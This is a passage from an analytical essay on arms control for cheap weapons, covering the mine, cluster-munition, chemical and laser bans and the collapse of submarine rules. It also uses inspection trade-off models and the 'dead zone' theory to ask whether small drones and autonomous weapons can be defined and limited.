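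Annual casualties from mines and other leftover explosives have nevertheless risen, from around 3,500 people killed or injured in 2013, the lowest total on record, to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. Civilians made up about 84 per cent of the 2025 total. Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty, accounted for half of that total, so the figures reflect wars outside the treaty more than how well its members comply with it.

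The treaty's rules on stockpiles have little effect on people who build homemade mines, which require only explosives, a battery and some wire. In 2024 homemade mines caused 2,077 casualties, compared with 1,540 for factory-made anti-personnel mines. Armed groups laid mines in ten countries that belong to the treaty. But casualties from factory-made mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, so governments and their old stocks remain a large part of the problem.

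### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The treaty has 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined recently. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will make mines again.

The Baltic and Polish defence ministers said in March 2025 that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security.

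The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently seen little need for anti-personnel mines. In January 2024 Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that there were far more efficient weapons, that mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that troops would have to watch the minefields around the clock. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty banning them. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability.

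Governments may have put more weight on the war in Ukraine, where Russian minefields had slowed the 2023 counter-offensive, and they may also have wanted to show resolve. Either way, mines were cheap to acquire. Poland has considered laying a million mines along its borders with Russia and Belarus, which would cost $3 million to $30 million at the old UN prices. A government might pay that even if it doubts it will ever use them.

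The treaty's exit rules may also have encouraged governments to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the departing state is at war. Ukraine could not lawfully leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Landmine Monitor considers this unlawful, because the treaty has no provision for suspension and its drafters meant it to apply in wartime. The wartime rule is meant to keep parties in the treaty when it matters most, but it also gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

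### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and then act like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions follows the design of the mine ban. It prohibits the weapons completely, sets deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing land, and requires annual reports instead of inspections. Parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 1.5 million munitions containing nearly 180 million smaller explosives, and monitors have found no use by a party since governments adopted the text.

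The prohibition exempts more advanced munitions with fewer than ten explosives, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and attack a single target, and have electronic devices to destroy or disable itself if it fails. This exemption moved armies towards a better and more expensive weapon that left fewer unexploded remnants. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the drafters of both bans kept the main rule simple and put the difficult compromises into the definitions.

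In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its government argued that it needed the weapons to stop a large attacking force and that Russia was already using them. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is a party, have fired them since 2022. The United States, also outside the convention, began sending Ukraine cluster shells from its old stocks in July 2023, when ordinary artillery shells were running short. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, August 2026) warned of new threats of procurement and proliferation.

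Scharre and Lamberth argue that one successful agreement makes the next easier, and suggest that the mine ban probably made the cluster munition ban possible. Lithuania's example suggests that one exit may also make the next easier. It left the cluster convention in March 2025, and in the same month its defence minister joined the call to leave the mine ban. In 2022, before any party had left either ban, Scharre and Lamberth judged both largely successful. That still describes most parties' behaviour, but no longer that of Russia's European neighbours.

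### Chemical weapons

Some chemical weapons are cheaper than any mine. Chlorine, for example, is an industrial chemical that waterworks buy by the tonne. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans using toxic chemicals as weapons and making, holding or transferring them for that purpose. Because the ban depends on purpose, waterworks can still legally keep chlorine for treating water.

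The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which the mine ban and the Biological Weapons Convention lack. States declare their weapons, their former production sites and the commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit the plants to check the declarations. A party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory at short notice, and the other party has no right to refuse, but no party has done so.

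Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. In July 2023, inspectors confirmed that the last of these, in the United States, had been destroyed. This was more than 11 years after the extended deadline, largely because safely burning or neutralising old munitions is slow and unpopular with people who live nearby. It can also be expensive, even when the weapons were cheap.

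Syria shows that inspectors could miss parts of a chemical weapons programme. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for further attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and one with chlorine at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW set out to examine more than 100 further sites that may have been part of the programme.

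The inspectorate did at least establish who was responsible. In November 2017 Russia used its UN Security Council veto to end the joint investigation that had been naming the perpetrators. The following year the convention's members, none of whom can veto its decisions, voted to give the OPCW the job of identifying them. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps did little to punish Assad, but the Mine Ban Treaty has not led to even an official finding about the mines on the Thai border.

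Scharre and Lamberth think gas has some military use, since even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing, vision and aim. They attribute the restraint in using it to revulsion and to fear that an enemy would respond with gas, and note that Assad had no reason to fear such a response. Modern armies also have protective equipment and can kill more reliably with explosives, so most of them give up little by obeying the ban.

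The war in Ukraine is testing the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on riot-control gas, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, though it did not say who was responsible. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping such grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of cover. If so, cheap drones have given armies a new use for a cheap chemical, because they can easily drop small amounts into a single trench.

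### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol prohibits using or transferring these lasers but does not cover producing or possessing them, and it has no inspection system.

Blinding laser weapons were close to deployment. A Chinese company offered a portable one for sale in 1995, and the United States was developing laser systems that could damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled one of these, the Laser Countermeasure System, in the same month that negotiators adopted the protocol. No army is known to have adopted blinding as a regular method of war since then, although consumers can now cheaply buy laser pointers strong enough to injure an eye.

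The protocol on blinding lasers required armies to give up little. They may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and damage equipment, and they may use "dazzlers" that blind a person only temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the ban's success to this narrow scope and to the special horror of blindness. The case suggests that a weapon can be banned before armies depend on it, but it is weaker evidence that a ban can hold without verification, since few armies have had much reason to cheat.

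### Small arms

No global agreement limits how many rifles or pistols a state may own. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that the world had about a billion firearms at the end of 2017. Civilians held about 857 million of them, armed forces 133 million and police 23 million. A limit on military firearms would have covered about 13 per cent of the total, and every government would have had to reveal what its soldiers carried.

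States agreed on measures that interfere less with their own forces. Under the UN's 2001 Programme of Action on small arms, they promised to control production, stockpiles and exports to curb illegal trade. During the negotiations, the United States refused to accept limits on civilian ownership or a ban on supplying armed groups. The 2005 International Tracing Instrument asks governments to put a unique mark on every weapon, keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and answer other governments' tracing requests. Neither agreement is legally binding. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty is binding, but Russia has not joined it and the United States has signed without ratifying.

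Small-arms agreements rely almost entirely on governments to report their own compliance, and nobody has a reliable measure of how much illegal trade the agreements have prevented. Tracing can show where a gun left the legal market, which may help a government close that route. It works less well for guns that people assemble from parts or print at home, because these may have no serial number. Small arms resemble small drones more closely than mines or gas do, because every army wants them and civilians own most of them.

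### Submarines and the limits of reciprocity

Submarines were a relatively cheap way to fight a naval power. The main German type of the Second World War cost roughly a fortieth as much as the battleship Bismarck. Under the 1930 London treaty, submarines could attack merchant ships only under the same rules as surface warships. They could not sink a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was near.

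Governments renewed the rule in a separate agreement in 1936, before the rest of the treaty expired. Germany accepted it that year, and nearly 50 states had done so by 1939. The rule looked promising by most of Scharre and Lamberth's standards because it was fairly clear, all the leading naval powers had accepted it, and survivors could report violations.

The rule was dangerous to obey because a submarine had to surface to stop a ship, which exposed its thin hull to gunfire. It also had no room for the people it was supposed to save. At the start of the war, German submarines had orders to follow the rule. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a submarine commander mistook the passenger liner Athenia for an armed ship and sank it, killing more than 110 people. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made them part of its defences.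 Germany relaxed its orders step by step, and in August 1940 it declared a zone around Britain in which its submarines would sink ships without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had led the German submarine fleet, had violated the 1936 agreement. It did not base his sentence on those violations, because the British and American navies had also sunk ships without warning.

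Reciprocity means that each side keeps a rule because it fears the other side will answer a violation in kind. Scharre and Lamberth think this fear restrains armies in wartime more than law or public opinion does. It did little to protect merchant ships because Germany had much less to lose than Britain. Britain depended on imports by sea, while its navy had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans, leaving few to sink in return. With gas, both sides had stocks and vulnerable cities, so either could have made the other regret using it first.

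Reciprocity can also speed up the collapse of a rule. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities for fear of retaliation, until German aircraft hit central London by mistake and Britain struck back. As with the Athenia, an error by a few men weakened a rule their government was still observing.

The Mine Ban Treaty binds its parties even if an enemy lays mines against them, whereas many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol on the condition that they could answer a gas attack with gas. An unconditional ban prevents one violation from releasing every party from its obligations, but it is a heavy burden on a state whose likely enemy has never joined. Global Rift reports that, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, Russia's mass use of mines has given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage". The five countries that left the treaty all border Russia or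 its ally Belarus.

### Low price or high military usefulness

The table shows how the main conditions apply to the six cases. The ratings of military value are judgments of how useful each weapon is to the governments with the strongest reason to use it.

| Weapon | Military value | Clarity of the rule | Can others see a violation? | Important states outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate; higher beside a hostile army | High | Use often; hidden stocks rarely | Russia, China, United States | Most parties comply; five left |
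| Cluster munitions | High against massed troops | High, with technical exemptions | Use often; hidden stocks rarely | Russia, Ukraine, United States | Parties comply; one left |
| Chemical weapons | Low against protected troops | High | Declared stocks yes; hidden ones often not | Few | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
| Blinding lasers | Low | High | With difficulty | Few | Held |
| Small arms | Essential | No ceiling to define | Partly | Most would have had to agree | Tracing and transfer rules only |
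| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Very high | Fairly high | Usually | None of the main naval powers | Collapsed |

Military usefulness explains these results better than price does. Chlorine and laser pointers are cheap, yet most armies have obeyed the bans on using them as weapons. Submarines were the most expensive item on the list, and the rule on their use failed most completely. The main naval powers had all accepted that rule and violations were easy to see, so the number of parties and the quality of verification cannot explain its failure. The failure can be explained by the fact that the rule was impractical to follow and sinking ships without warning was militarily valuable.

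Scharre and Lamberth also argue that complete bans usually do better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The laser protocol complicates this, since it lets armies use most lasers and has still held. Soldiers lose little by obeying it, which is also true of the ban on gas.

Judging a weapon's usefulness after a treaty on it has failed risks circular reasoning. The statements by the Latvian, Estonian and Finnish armed forces help avoid this because they came before the withdrawals. They suggest that mines were not very useful, yet the governments left the treaty anyway. Usefulness therefore has to include the value of keeping a weapon available for a war that a government fears, and that value can rise quickly even if the weapon has not changed.

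Price still affects how a limit fails. Because mines are cheap, armed groups can make their own, and a state that leaves a treaty can rearm quickly. A country that abandoned the naval treaties needed several years to build a battleship, while a country that leaves the mine ban can order a million mines with a small part of one year's defence budget. Small attack drones are also cheap, and they are far more useful to Ukraine than mines were to Latvia in 2024.

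## Testing whether a cheap system can be limited at all

Governments more readily give up weapons that are of little use to them. But two rivals may fail to agree even on a limit that would benefit both, because each has to let the other check its compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but what inspectors see may also help their own government in a war. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose serious weaknesses, no agreement is possible.

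### Why states refuse inspections

Between the world wars, governments limited warships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies and newspapers could follow its progress, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so only inspectors could have checked whether countries were obeying a limit. Britain opposed inspections because they would have shown how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

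Iraq faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, but the danger was to Saddam Hussein himself. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors could confirm this only by entering Saddam's palaces and questioning the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam. The CIA was helping his opponents and had already placed agents in inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

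The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both governments decided the risk was acceptable.

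### Two conditions for an agreement

Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. Coe and Vaynman also extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold. An agreement with inspections has to meet two conditions, given here without the discount that the model applies to future gains:

*Complying: P × S ≥ G − k*

*Accepting inspection: I + E − k ≤ T*

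- ***P*** is the chance that cheating comes to light.
- ***S*** is the value the agreement creates for the two states together, compared with what they would have if it collapsed.
- ***G*** is the expected military gain from cheating, before paying for the weapons.
- ***k*** is the cost of the weapons.
- ***I*** is what the inspecting state could get by using its inspectors' knowledge in a war or an arms race.
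- ***E*** is what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, before paying for the weapons.
- ***T*** is the total value the two states can share while the agreement lasts.

A state will comply if it risks losing more by cheating than it expects to gain. For both states to accept inspection, the inspecting state must prefer keeping the agreement to exploiting what it has learned, and the inspected state must prefer keeping it to throwing the inspectors out.

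The example below uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. In both columns *T* is 100, *E* is 50 and *G* is 14.

| | Costly weapon | Cheap weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the weapons (*k*) | 6 | 1 |
| Value the agreement creates (*S*) | 20 | 16 |
| Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | 40% | 81% |
| Highest *I* that the agreement can survive | 56 | 51 |
| *I* when inspections are thorough enough to deter cheating | 50 | 60 |
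| Is an agreement possible? | Yes | No |

For the cheap weapon, cheating would bring a net gain of 14 − 1 = 13, so the chance of detection has to be at least 13/16, or 81 per cent. Inspections that thorough would give the inspecting state 60, but the agreement can survive only if that state gets no more than 51. The example keeps *S* and *G* fixed as inspections become more thorough, although both can change in the full model.

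Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Negotiators may therefore gain more by protecting unrelated secrets than by building a better detector.

### Where low unit cost enters

A low unit cost affects three parts of the test. Giving up one cheap weapon saves little money, so it adds less to *S*. Cheating also costs less. 80,000 secret FPV drones would cost about $32 million, roughly the price of three tanks. And small weapons that many workshops can make quickly require more intrusive inspections for the same chance of detection.

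The saving on a whole force can still be large. Eight million FPV drones a year at $400 each cost $3.2 billion, so an agreement that halved production would save $1.6 billion a year. *S* also includes the damage from any war the agreement prevents, which depends little on the price of a drone.

Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections cost very little compared with weapons. This seems reasonable for known drone factories. Five full-time inspectors at each of 160 Ukrainian manufacturers, at $200,000 per inspector, would cost $160 million a year, or 5 per cent of that $3.2 billion. The assumption is weaker if inspectors also have to search for unregistered workshops.

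The amount a treaty permits affects *G*. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less. The same applies to drones. A hidden stock of 80,000 FPV drones would last an army of 100 brigades about ten days if each brigade used 2,500 a month. If both sides could keep millions, that stock would probably not be a militarily significant violation, meaning one large enough to change the outcome of a conflict. Under a complete ban it might be, since the other side would have none. A high ceiling is therefore easier to monitor adequately than a ban, but it restrains armies less.

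### Running the test before drafting

Negotiators can work through the conditions in this order:

1. **Decide which violations matter and how reliably monitoring must catch them.** This is partly a political choice. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation.
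2. **Ask whether each side can reach that level with its own satellites and spies.** If it can, the agreement needs no inspections and gives neither side new access to the other's secrets.
3. **If it cannot, list what else inspectors would see.** The armed forces and security services should say which of these things they could let an enemy know.
4. **If the risk is too high, look for a safer method or a narrower limit.** A neutral inspectorate can help if both sides trust it to keep secrets, which Iraq had good reason not to do.

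Better technology does not always make the test easier to pass. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a new sensor helps most when the inspected state can confirm exactly what the sensor collects. A sensor that might secretly record more can make inspections less acceptable, even if it detects violations better.

### Distinguishability and integration

Negotiators will rarely have reliable numbers for *P* and *I*. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a rougher way to judge both from the technology.

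Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, how organisations develop and deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, monitoring has to be more intrusive to catch cheating.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the civilian economy. When it is high, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed models, for example, might learn how much the country could produce in a war. Vaynman and Volpe treat a low unit cost as a sign of high integration, because cheap technologies spread more easily.

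They classified 24 weapons technologies, dividing some into periods, which gave 29 episodes in four zones.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970 |
| Low | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| High | High | 16 | 16 | Warships, artillery, drones before 2006 |
| Low | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones from 2006, biological weapons from 1953, motor vehicles, space technology from 1970 |

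Vaynman and Volpe call the zone in the bottom row the "dead zone", because checking compliance there requires intrusive inspections that states have strong reasons to refuse. A low price alone does not put a weapon there. Ordinary artillery shells cost $100 to $1,000, according to Vaynman and Volpe, but artillery is easy to recognise and its main civilian use is to trigger avalanches.

Drones entered the dead zone in 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial licence for them. Until then, most were military aircraft such as the Predator, which needed special bases and data links. Civilian and military drones then began to share designs, parts and tasks, and users could convert one into the other with few changes. Businesses also adopted drones for farming, construction and deliveries. Drones became harder to limit because military ones were less distinguishable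 from civilian ones and the technology was more integrated into the civilian economy.

Cyber weapons have been in the dead zone since 1969, when ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, began operating. Attackers and defenders use many of the same tools. For example, a bank and a thief can both use Nmap, a free program that scans networks for weak points, to find flaws in the bank's network. An inspector who examined a state's cyber tools could learn which software flaws the state knew about, and could then exploit or repair them.

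### How far to trust the classification

Outside the dead zone, 21 of 24 episodes produced some kind of agreement, compared with one of five inside it. If agreements had nothing to do with the zones, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But that calculation assumes the researchers classified the technologies without being influenced by the outcomes.

Vaynman and Volpe's codebook tells the coder to weigh the attributes but gives no formula. They gave chemical weapons and modern biological weapons identical scores (low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration) but put chemical weapons in a better zone. They explain that the chemical industry had fewer valuable secrets left to protect and that governments persuaded it to accept inspections. This is plausible, but it bases the classification on the history of the negotiations,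 which the classification is supposed to explain.

The dates are also debatable. The date for drones is based on a single American licence, but the change was probably gradual. Few organisations had networked computers in 1969, and the earliest talks on banning cyber weapons that Vaynman and Volpe mention took place in 1996. The decades before that provide little evidence about whether a ban was possible.

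The dead zone contains only five episodes, so each one matters a great deal. The summary of cases lists failed proposals for drones, cyber weapons and space weapons but none for motor vehicles, so they hardly test the theory. The agreement credited to drones before 2006 consisted of export controls, which did not limit any state's own force. Those controls continued after 2006, although they covered a shrinking share of drones.

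The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and possessing biological weapons. Its drafters left out verification because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. Inspectors would also have needed access to laboratories and drug companies, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union later violated the treaty in ways that other governments found hard to detect. Negotiations to add verification failed, and the convention still has no permanent system for checking compliance. Daley attributes this partly to the technology and partly to political disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls.

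Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as only moderate support for their theory. The convention shows that states will sign an agreement they cannot verify, at least when many of them think the weapon has little military use, which few armies would say about drones today.

Some technologies have moved between zones. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of the change to these visible differences, while Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites, and both probably helped. Space technology moved the other way once a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also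 sabotage one, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

### Escaping the zone with a narrower limit

Optimists can reply that "drones" is too broad a category to test. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some advanced drones remained almost exclusively military after 2006. A long-range attack drone built around a warhead is easier to distinguish from a civilian aircraft than an FPV drone is from a hobbyist's racing drone. A limit on long-range attack drones alone might therefore fall outside the dead zone, but states could still spend the savings on FPV drones.

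*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar case for narrower limits on AI. It argues that although arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, states could still control the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without an ideal balance between transparency and security. It also argues that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating. If governments believed this, *S* would be very large and even a modest chance of detection could deter cheating. The large computing centres that train such systems may also be easier to monitor than small workshops. States have no comparable reason to limit cheap drones, since an army can gain from having more of them without risking a catastrophe for itself.

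Special chips might eventually help prove that a particular drone is non-military, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests, but a state could stop the checks at any time.

Vaynman and Volpe recommend regulating behaviour when a technology is in the dead zone. Péczeli (2024) likewise wants arms control for emerging technologies to manage competition rather than limit development. A rule against attacking power stations with drones, for instance, would not require anyone to count drones or inspect factories, but other states could respond only after an attack.

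## Defining what is limited

A limit on some drones may be feasible where a limit on all drones is not, but its drafters have to say which drones it covers. They can define them by size, weight, range, payload or price, by how many fly together, by what they attack, or by how much they do without a person. The defining feature should be one that outsiders can observe and builders cannot change without losing much military effect. Japan built unstable ships to stay under the 600-ton line of 1930, so exploiting that line at least meant having worse ships. Drone builders could get around many of the lines negotiators might draw while giving up almost nothing.

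### Size and weight

Altmann and Suter (2023), in *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, classify weapons by a single measurement. Uncrewed aircraft up to 2 metres across count as small, and those below 0.2 metres count as very small. Missiles less than 69 millimetres in diameter count as small, and those up to 40 millimetres count as very small.

The 2-metre class includes most of the cheap drones in Ukraine. The Mavic, a hobby quadcopter made by the Chinese company DJI, measures 0.38 metres along its diagonal. Russia's Lancet attack drone has a wingspan of about 1 metre, and the American Switchblade 600 about 1.8 metres. The Shahed-136, at 2.5 metres, is too large for the class. None of the 20 armed drones in Altmann and Suter's database was very small, because tiny aircraft can carry very little. For example, one 9-centimetre civilian quadcopter can lift only 15 grams.

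The 69-millimetre limit excludes shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles such as the Stinger, which is 70 millimetres wide. Altmann and Suter found no missiles below the limit in use in Ukraine by early 2023, so a ban on them would have been mostly preventive. Their figures for the average shape and density of existing small missiles imply that a 40-millimetre missile weighs about 1.6 kilograms and a 20-millimetre one about 200 grams. A maker could take a 68-millimetre missile out of the "small" class by slightly thickening its casing.

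Inspectors can check size with a tape measure, provided the treaty says whether the wings are folded or open. How hard a size limit is to evade depends on whether it restricts larger or smaller drones. If the treaty limits drones larger than 2 metres, an attacker could scale a Shahed down to 2 metres, but payload shrinks roughly with the cube of a drone's length, so each would carry about half as much and the attacker would need twice as many. If the treaty instead limits drones smaller than 2 metres, the maker of the Switchblade 600 could avoid the limit by adding a little over 20 centimetres of wing, which might also improve the drone's range.

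Weight has similar strengths, but a definition needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which Russia has since left, counted only tanks weighing at least 16.5 tonnes but set no minimum weight for combat aircraft and helicopters. Altmann and Suter point out that an armed drone of any size would count as a combat aircraft or helicopter. The treaty allowed each of two groups of states 2,000 attack helicopters, fewer than the FPV drones one Ukrainian brigade needs in a month.

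Designers can also fit more weaponry into a permitted weight. Altmann and Suter found full figures for ten small armed drones, which weighed 1.8 to 15 kilograms at take-off. Weapons made up 19 per cent of that weight on average and 31 per cent at most. Under a 5-kilogram ceiling, a drone with the average share would carry about 0.95 kilograms of weapons, and one with the highest share would carry about 1.55, over 60 per cent more. Size and weight also don't distinguish a quadcopter carrying a grenade from the same model carrying a camera.

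### Range and payload

A range threshold would separate Shahed-type drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres, from most FPV drones. The UN Register of Conventional Arms sets one at 25 kilometres for its missile category. As Altmann and Suter described it in 2023, that category included remotely piloted vehicles but not yet autonomous ones. A government could argue that a drone flying itself to fixed coordinates had no pilot and did not need to be reported, although others could reply that it was a cruise missile.

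Range also changes with the battery, the load and the radio link. The best lithium-ion batteries stored nearly 300 watt-hours per kilogram in 2019, and an American research consortium was aiming for 500. A battery that met that target would extend a drone's range from 24 kilometres to 40 at the same weight. An army could evade a range limit by fitting the weaker battery for inspections, or by having a larger aircraft carry short-range drones most of the way.

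Payload is closer to what makes a weapon dangerous. The small armed drones in the database carried between 0.2 and 2.5 kilograms, far below the 500 kilograms at which the strictest missile export controls begin. A 5-kilogram threshold would cover Shahed-type drones but almost no FPV drones. An army could evade the limit by splitting a 10-kilogram charge among five drones, which would work against soldiers in the open but not against a bunker.

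Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, notes that a high payload was a reliable sign of a drone's military purpose until manufacturers began designing civilian drones to carry freight and scientific instruments. Owners can often remove or replace a drone's weapon, so an inspection shows only how the drone was equipped at the time.

### Price

Price is a poor way to define a weapon, because it can change while the weapon stays the same. Suppose a treaty covered armed drones costing less than $3,000. The Pentagon's small attack drones would be exempt in the first round of purchases, at $5,000 each, and covered in the last, at $2,300. Inflation of 3 per cent a year would also reduce the value of the $3,000 threshold to about $2,230 in today's money after ten years.

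Governments could also manipulate the price. A state-owned factory could charge its own army $3,001 for a $400 drone, and the state would keep the extra money. Others could invoice the airframe, warhead and guidance module separately. Inspectors cannot determine a drone's price by examining it. The price range that Congress has considered for "attritable" aircraft is more workable because Congress can see the Pentagon's contracts, whereas a treaty partner would have to trust its rival's accounts.

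### Swarms and salvoes

Drones in a swarm exchange information and adjust to one another, while drones in a salvo fly independently. An American test in 2016 used 103 unarmed Perdix drones that made decisions collectively, changed formation and closed gaps when members dropped out. Russia sent dozens of armed drones at a time against Ukrainian infrastructure in 2022, but Altmann and Suter think these drones probably did not coordinate. A practical test is whether the remaining drones change their behavior after a defender shoots one down.

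A treaty could prohibit launching more than, say, 100 armed drones together, whether or not they coordinate. Radar operators could count them, and the rule would cover mass attacks like Russia's. But an army could launch 99 with almost the same effect, or send two groups half an hour apart, so drafters would have to specify the area and period in which launches count as one attack. The rule would also not cover a group of five drones that searched for targets together.

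Coordination between drones is harder to observe than the number of drones. Radio traffic between them is one sign of it, but drones can also coordinate using cameras instead of radio. Drones in a light show can look coordinated even though each is following a preprogrammed route.

Altmann and Suter expect swarm attacks to depend largely on autonomy, since people can hardly steer a hundred drones one by one. But a swarm could divide up the routes by itself while a commander chose every target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover it. They also cite a proposal by the analyst Zachary Kallenborn to treat autonomous armed swarms above a certain number of drones as weapons of mass destruction, perhaps adjusting the threshold for the type and size of their munitions. The threshold would have to be higher for small drones.

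### Intended target

Some weapons attack only one kind of object. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that circles over an area, looks for signals from enemy radars and dives into a radar it detects. A rule could permit weapons that target objects and prohibit those that target people. But it would still allow a drone programmed to attack trucks, even though the drone would kill the drivers. An army could also satisfy inspectors with software that recognises only vehicles, then load a target profile for people the next day.

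The 1995 laser protocol defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, as lasers designed to blind. The Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, considered similar language about a system's design purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained on 4 September 2026 that what matters is what a system can do.

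### Three definitions of autonomy

The most common definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a 2012 US Defense Department directive, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. The 2023 version covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive classifies weapons as "semi-autonomous" if they are intended to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

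In 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross gave a shorter definition, describing autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention".

The latest CCW text is paragraph 25 of the report the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. It describes a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. The text has no legal force, and Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a review conference in November failed to open treaty negotiations.

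The Red Cross and American definitions do not require that the weapon be able to kill. Altmann and Suter consider the word "lethal" too restrictive, because an autonomous weapon may attack equipment, sometimes with people inside. The CCW group kept the word as part of a compromise. Several delegations understood the compromise to cover any weapon that can kill, even when a particular attack destroys only property.

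Delegates also argued over whether the definition should include "identify". An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of that session. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says the chair later put "identify" back. If a machine must perform all three functions to meet the definition, each added function gives a government another chance to claim that a person performed it.

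Even the word "select" is unclear. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to find enemy tanks in a valley, and the weapon finds one. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) asks whether selection includes the operator's choice of tanks as a category or only the weapon's choice of a particular tank. If it includes both, no existing weapon selects entirely by itself. Sari would therefore focus less on the list of functions and more on how the operator and the weapon divide the work.

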